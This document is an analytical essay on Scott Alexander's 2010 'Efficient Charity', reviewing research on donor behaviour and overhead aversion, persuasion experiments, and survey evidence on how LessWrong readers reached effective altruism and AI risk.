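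The ambiguity is harmless because the gap is so wide. A charity that loses half its income to overhead has to be more than twice as good at everything else to come out ahead, and Alexander's is ten times as good. Among GiveWell's current top charities, the highest cost per life saved is about 1.6 times the lowest, so overhead of 50 per cent could change the ranking if the estimates left it out. GiveWell warns that many commonly cited figures omit some costs, such as those of delivering a treatment, and says it tries to count everything. Donors who use its estimates should therefore not subtract overhead again.

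Donors do dislike overhead, as Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy showed in *Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (2014). They sent appeals to 40,000 potential donors. Some letters said an earlier gift had provided seed money for the project, some that it would match new donations, and some that it had paid for the overhead, so all new money would go to the programme. The letters about overhead raised 75 per cent more than those about seed money and 89 per cent more than those about matching. In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers found that higher overhead reduced giving only when donors had to pay for it themselves. This suggests that donors want their own money to reach someone in need, and don't use overhead simply as a rough measure of efficiency, as Alexander assumes they do. If efficiency were their only concern, it wouldn't matter who paid for the overhead.

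That wish is easy to exploit. GiveWell's *Three Cups of Tea scandal* discusses the Central Asia Institute, which built schools in Pakistan and Afghanistan and had four stars from Charity Navigator. The institute reported low administrative costs, yet it spent less than half its money on building and running schools. The American broadcaster CBS looked into nearly 30 of the 141 schools the institute listed. Some were being used to store spinach or hay, and roughly half were empty, built by someone else or getting no support.

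Alexander's $500 is a price for nets in general, but a donor also has to choose a particular charity, and a good method does not guarantee good results. GiveWell made Population Services International (PSI), which sold and distributed nets, a top choice in 2007. An older GiveWell review put the cost of PSI's nets at under $1,000 per infant death averted, provided people used them properly. GiveWell later found that net use had risen by 12 to 14 per cent in PSI's areas, compared with 23 to 28 per cent across sub-Saharan Africa. It removed PSI from its top list, though it did not conclude that the charity was having no effect.

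### Do donors only lack information?

Alexander thinks donors choose poorly only because they never notice the alternatives. If he is right, we would expect donors to be badly informed about charities and to choose better once informed.

There is good evidence that donors are badly informed. Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues ran five studies for *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* (2020). They asked members of the public and students how the most effective charities helping the global poor compare with average ones. The typical answer was that the most effective do 1.5 times as much good, while experts put the difference at about 100 times. The experts' figure is an opinion, and GiveWell's revisions are a reason to treat it cautiously, but the public's answer would be far too low even if that figure were ten times too high. In the final study,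 people who learned about the difference gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one, as Alexander would have predicted.

Jonathan Berman, Alixandra Barasch and colleagues report in *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018) that many people chose a less effective charity because they preferred its cause, even when given figures that made charities easy to compare. People relied much more on such figures when choosing investments or allocating aid on behalf of an organisation. This supports Alexander's observation that people who are careful with their own money are careless with charity, but it undermines his explanation, because these donors had the alternatives in front of them. Many people seem to regard a personal gift as a matter of taste and reserve calculation for investments and for decisions in which they answer to someone else.

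Caviola, Schubert and Joshua Greene reach a similar view in a research review, *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (2021). They attribute ineffective giving partly to mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that low overhead means high impact, and partly to motives that correcting those beliefs would not change. People feel more for those close to them, respond weakly to the number of people in need, and like to divide their gifts among several causes. The experiments suggest that Alexander was too optimistic when he guessed that few informed donors would still choose the painting, although none of them tested his example.

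### Can an argument change what people give?

Nobody appears to have tested Alexander's essay on readers, and the before-and-after questionnaire that a LessWrong user proposed during the contest is still a good idea. The closest comparison is a later contest that included a proper test. In *Philosophy Contest*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2019), who ran the contest with the psychologist Fiery Cushman, offered $1,000, half of it for charity, for an argument that would make people give more. Earlier work in his laboratory had found that a true story about a child rescued from poverty raised donations by about $1 out of a possible $10, while philosophical arguments appeared to have no effect.

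Schwitzgebel and Cushman picked 20 entries and tested them on about 2,500 online workers. They then showed each of the best five to about 335 more people, while 471 others read a passage about energy from a school science textbook. Every participant had a one in ten chance of a $10 bonus and decided in advance how much of it to give to one of six charities. The textbook group gave $2.58 on average. The averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98, around 45 per cent more overall than the textbook group gave, though the differences among the five were too small for the test to distinguish reliably.

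In their winning argument, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote that $25 could prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argued that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child. Like Alexander, they put a price on a stranger's welfare and ask readers to compare it with something they already value.

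The result gives some support to the view that arguments can work, but it is weak evidence that they can do what Alexander mainly wanted, which was to get people to choose better charities. The researchers measured only how much participants gave from a small windfall minutes after reading. Alexander's essay would also have been ineligible for the contest, which limited entries to 500 words and excluded historical events and imaginary individuals. The contest therefore did not test his examples of the painting and the lawyer, which may be what persuades people.

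Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood studied real donors in *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017). Freedom from Hunger, an American charity, mailed fundraising letters about one person it had helped, and some letters added scientific evidence that its programme worked. Overall, the evidence did not change how many people gave or how much. Among recent donors, those who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small ones gave less. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about results and small donors more about the warm glow of giving, which evidence may spoil. If so, an essay like Alexander's could improve some readers' giving and discourage others.

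Caviola and Greene have had more success by asking donors to give up less. In *Boosting the Impact of Charitable Giving with Donation Bundling and Micromatching* (2023), they let people divide a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one chosen by experts. This raised donations to effective charities by 76 per cent compared with making people choose between the two, and matching funds raised them further. Their website, Giving Multiplier, uses the same method and raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Its users don't follow Alexander's advice to give only to the best charity, but they do follow Yudkowsky's advice to buy fuzzies and utilons separately, although they can buy both in one transaction.

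## Did it bring LessWrong readers to effective altruism and to AI risk?

There is plenty of evidence that effective altruists used Alexander's essay to introduce newcomers to their ideas, and a little testimony from readers, but nobody kept a record of who gave differently after reading it. Surveys have asked people how they found the movement, but it is hard to isolate a single essay's effect from the results.

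### An introduction for newcomers

About sixty later posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to *Efficient Charity*, and several of them come from people looking for recruits. In November 2011, the month 80,000 Hours launched, a LessWrong user linked to it when announcing a new website on careers for "optimal philanthropy". A February 2012 recruitment notice for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, also links to it.

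The reprint of *Efficient Charity* on the movement's main website is dated 3 September 2013. The editors added a note to the passage about the lawyer, saying that the value of earning to give is likely to vary between individuals. Below the text, they now invite readers to take a free eight-week course on effective altruism. Carey (2015) put the essay first in the part of *The Effective Altruism Handbook* on evaluating charities. In their introduction to the handbook, Singer and the philosopher William MacAskill trace the movement to GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. Their short history does not mention the essay or the contest.

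Tyler Alterman called the essay "now-classic" in 2016, while looking for a general introduction to effective altruism to put on the front page of the movement's website. He wanted something other than Alexander's essay, which covers only how to choose a charity and support it.

In 2023, Jeff Kaufman wrote that he thinks the effective altruism movement began sometime between the start of 2008 and 2012. He counts the contest among the signs that it was forming, because several people were working together to put shared ideas into a form that would spread. He finds those ideas in writing from as early as 2003. If he is right, the cause already had followers when Alexander wrote his essay.

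### What readers reported

Some of the best testimony is in the comments under the essay. One reader felt "particularly awakened" by the passage on overhead, as overhead had been a major factor in their giving. Another doubted that the lawyer in the essay should stay at a harmful firm, but promised to look at GiveWell before their household next decided where to tithe. Alexander wanted changes like these, although neither reader came back to say what they gave.

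The economics teacher who later asked his students to price an iPad in dead children had first said he would assign them the essay to explain opportunity cost. A commenter quoted Derek Sivers, founder of the online music shop CD Baby, who had apparently written on Facebook that no other article he had read in the past six months had affected him as much. In the quoted words, Sivers did not say whether the essay had affected his donations.

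In 2018 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked which piece of writing had got people more involved in the movement. One person named Alexander's essay among the posts that had led them to GiveWell. Another named *Money: The Unit of Caring*, the Yudkowsky post from which Alexander adapted his example of a lawyer. That reader had hardly thought about doing good before, and went on to take careers advice from 80,000 Hours, become a software engineer, pledge at least a tenth of their income and start an organisation. The influence of the two posts is hard to separate because many people who read one had read the other.

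### Where people first heard of the movement

Effective altruists have surveyed their own movement every year or two since 2014, asking respondents to choose from a list where they first heard of effective altruism. In 2014, 39 per cent chose LessWrong, more than any other source. By 2019 only 9.6 per cent did, the same share as for 80,000 Hours and less than the 14 per cent who chose personal contacts. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss found that LessWrong and Alexander's blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, had become less common answers, while personal contacts, podcasts, local groups and 80,000 Hours had become more common.

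In 2024 the figure for LessWrong was still below 10 per cent, but the figure for Alexander's blogs had risen from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent. Much of that rise may come from how people found the survey, since about one respondent in seven had followed a link from Astral Codex Ten. Without those respondents, the figure for his blogs is 4.6 per cent. The 2014 figure for LessWrong could likewise be too high if many respondents found that survey through the site.

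LessWrong's share of recruits could have fallen even if it brought in as many people as before, because the movement was also growing by other routes. Sleegers and Moss also found that people who joined early were more likely than later recruits to have come through LessWrong. This fits the view that the site mattered most in the years just after the essay appeared, though they warn that people from different sources may have dropped out at different rates.

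Someone who answers "LessWrong" may be thinking of Alexander, of Yudkowsky or of a meeting in a pub. The researchers have sometimes asked for details, and the replies do not favour the essay:

- In 2019, 58 people who had chosen LessWrong added a comment. About a quarter mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online, and about one in seven mentioned an event.
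- In the same year, 35 people who had chosen Slate Star Codex added a comment. About six named "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", a later post in which Alexander recommends giving away a tenth of one's income. No other post came up more than once.
- In 2024, among people who had first heard of the movement from a book, article or blog post and gave details, 34.7 per cent named Singer and 2.6 per cent named Alexander. That leaves out people who had chosen his blog from the main list.

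The numbers are small, and someone who first read about these ideas in 2010 may not remember the essay's title. But if the essay had been a main way people came into the movement, we would expect more people to name it.

Alexander's writing may have done more for people who had already heard of effective altruism. In a 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents said that Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved, or 17 per cent when those who reached the survey through the blog are excluded. Alexander clearly matters to the movement as a writer, but most of his influence probably comes from the hundreds of posts he has written since 2013 rather than from "Efficient Charity", his 2010 contest entry.

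### An audience that already agreed

LessWrong readers in December 2010 needed little persuading. Someone in the contest discussion had said that most of them already knew the subject, and Mijic had asked for an article aimed at outsiders.

Karnofsky confirmed this in the comments. He said that GiveWell was less well known overall than Charity Navigator but had a higher profile in a few communities, including LessWrong. He credited Sinick, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, among others. Vassar was then president of the Singularity Institute, and Salamon and Shulman did research there. So some of the people who first told LessWrong about GiveWell were already working on AI risk, and their interest in it did not come from reading about effective charity.

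GiveWell had a good reputation on the site, but one commenter questioned it, bringing up an old scandal in which GiveWell had promoted itself online under false pretences. The commenter also said that in 2009 GiveWell had taken in about $750,000 and passed on only $110,000 to charities. Another user checked the tax return and found that GiveWell had raised $374,000 that year and spent $340,000, including the $110,000 in grants.

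Karnofsky said GiveWell regretted the scandal. He said it had made grants in its early days because charities had no other reason to submit to a review. GiveWell now asked donors to give to the charities directly, and in 2009 it had tracked about $1 million in such gifts, against less than $300,000 in running costs. The critic accepted this and wished him well. This was the clearest change of mind in the thread, and it came from Karnofsky's figures rather than the essay. Alexander had offered to change his links if anyone could show him a better evaluator, and he kept GiveWell.

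### From malaria nets to the Singularity Institute

Alexander does not mention AI. He comes closest when he asks how a donor should compare malaria treatment with medical research that might find a cure, or with "a new kind of supercomputer that might speed up all medical research". He says there is no easy answer, "but the question has to be asked". This left some room for readers who already had another cause in mind to argue that it could do more good.

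One commenter wrote that "a lot of us already agree on the best available utility maximizing charity" and then turned to the "mundane" options, without needing to name it. Two months later, a LessWrong user linked to the essay in a discussion titled "Is GiveWell.org the best charity (excluding SIAI)?", referring to the Singularity Institute. Another commenter thought that donors should fund research on artificial intelligence instead of saving lives in Africa, because saving those lives would only prolong suffering. Others angrily rejected this, while one replied more mildly that anyone who enjoyed donating to Africa should give an equal amount to the Institute.

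The most specific case for the Institute came up in the discussion of blood donation. A bisexual man had avoided relationships with other men because the rules would then have barred him from giving blood. One commenter told him that he was making the wrong sacrifice and could donate to the Institute instead. The commenter reasoned that about a hundred people die every minute, so a gift that brought forward a good "Singularity" (the arrival of AI far more capable than people) by one minute would save about a hundred lives.

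By that arithmetic, $500 given to the Institute would match Alexander's price for nets if it brought the date forward by six-tenths of a second. Nobody could say whether a gift of that size would move the date by a second, by a week or at all. It is also unclear whether an earlier date would be better. Another commenter pointed out that a *bad* outcome would also "save" lives if it came sooner, because fewer people would be born in time to be killed by it. This is a good example of the rough estimates that Karnofsky argued donors should give little weight.

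On 26 December, two days after Alexander posted the essay, an announcement on LessWrong invited users interested in "optimal philanthropy" to give to the Singularity Institute while other donors were matching contributions. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the two posts together, since Alexander had written his for the contest weeks before. But one commenter on the essay thought the timing was good because readers would have it fresh in their minds "during the challenge", presumably the Institute's matching campaign.

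In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend its annual conference and was open to changing his mind.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director, linked to Alexander's essay in two posts in 2012. The first, "So You Want to Save the World", describes technical problems that researchers need to solve before machines overtake people. Muehlhauser tells readers that most of them can help best by donating, and that a banker who gives can do more good than a charity worker. Alexander had made the same argument about a lawyer, but for a different charity. In the second post, published in July, Muehlhauser answers a long critique of the Institute that Karnofsky had published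 on LessWrong that spring, and calls the Institute "an important target of optimal philanthropy".

The two men agreed that donors should look for the most good per dollar, but disagreed about how much to trust an argument when nobody can measure the result. Alexander gives no guidance on that question. Some LessWrong users sided with Karnofsky. A reader who had last given to a malaria charity recommended by GiveWell wrote, in a comment that begins *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, that the payoff from the Institute was "highly uncertain" and that near-term results were much clearer. Taking Alexander's advice seriously could therefore make a reader less likely to support work on AI risk.

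Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that he helped to lead, became one of the largest funders of work on the problem. Much of the field's money therefore came through a former sceptic who had spent years looking into it. He did not need to learn from Alexander's essay that charities should be compared.

### Alexander's own path

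Alexander was already writing on LessWrong, among people who worried about AI, when he entered the contest, so he isn't an example of someone who came to AI risk through charity either. He has since written a lot about both. In "Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk" (2022), he argued that people don't need a theory about distant generations to worry about AI, since it might kill them and everyone they know within decades.

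In another post from 2022, "Effective Altruism as a Tower of Assumptions", he compared the movement to a building. He argued that people who dislike the upper floors, such as its work on AI, can stay on the lower ones and still give a substantial part of their income to whatever they think does the most good. The ground floor is roughly the argument of his 2010 essay. In 2023, when the movement was under heavy criticism, he credited it with saving about 200,000 lives and listed its work on AI safety among its other achievements. In 2025 he co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years.

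### What effective altruists put first now

Global health was clearly the top cause in the 2015 survey, but AI risk is now roughly level with it. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 35 per cent of respondents called AI risks a top priority and 30 per cent called global health and poverty one. Respondents rated each cause separately. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70 per cent put AI risks at or near the top, and about 70 per cent put global health there. Many must have done both, although Alexander had told donors that they could not avoid choosing. The 2024 survey seems to be the latest, since a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been none in 2025.

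People more involved in the movement lean further towards AI. When asked to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent to long-term causes, which include AI risk, and 29.6 per cent to present-day causes that help people. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 per cent to long-term causes and 45.8 per cent to the present-day ones. Involvement may change people's priorities, or people who care about AI may find more to do in the movement.

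There is better evidence that individuals changed causes. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had left global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and the prevention of catastrophes. So nearly a quarter of all respondents had left poverty and nearly a quarter had moved to the long-term future, though they were not necessarily the same people. An essay about malaria nets could have led someone to AI risk in this way. Hundreds of the respondents seem to have made a similar move, but no survey shows how many of them started with Alexander.

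Readers who moved on to AI risk probably also needed to believe that more expected good is worth a greater chance of having no impact at all, which Alexander does not argue. Pedersen and Moss asked respondents whether they would accept that trade. People who agreed tended to rate AI risks higher and global health lower, but the average answer was neutral. Alexander's main examples all have a fixed price, such as $500 for a child's life, so his readers never have to consider a gift that will probably achieve nothing. They could agree with the whole essay and still give only to malaria nets.
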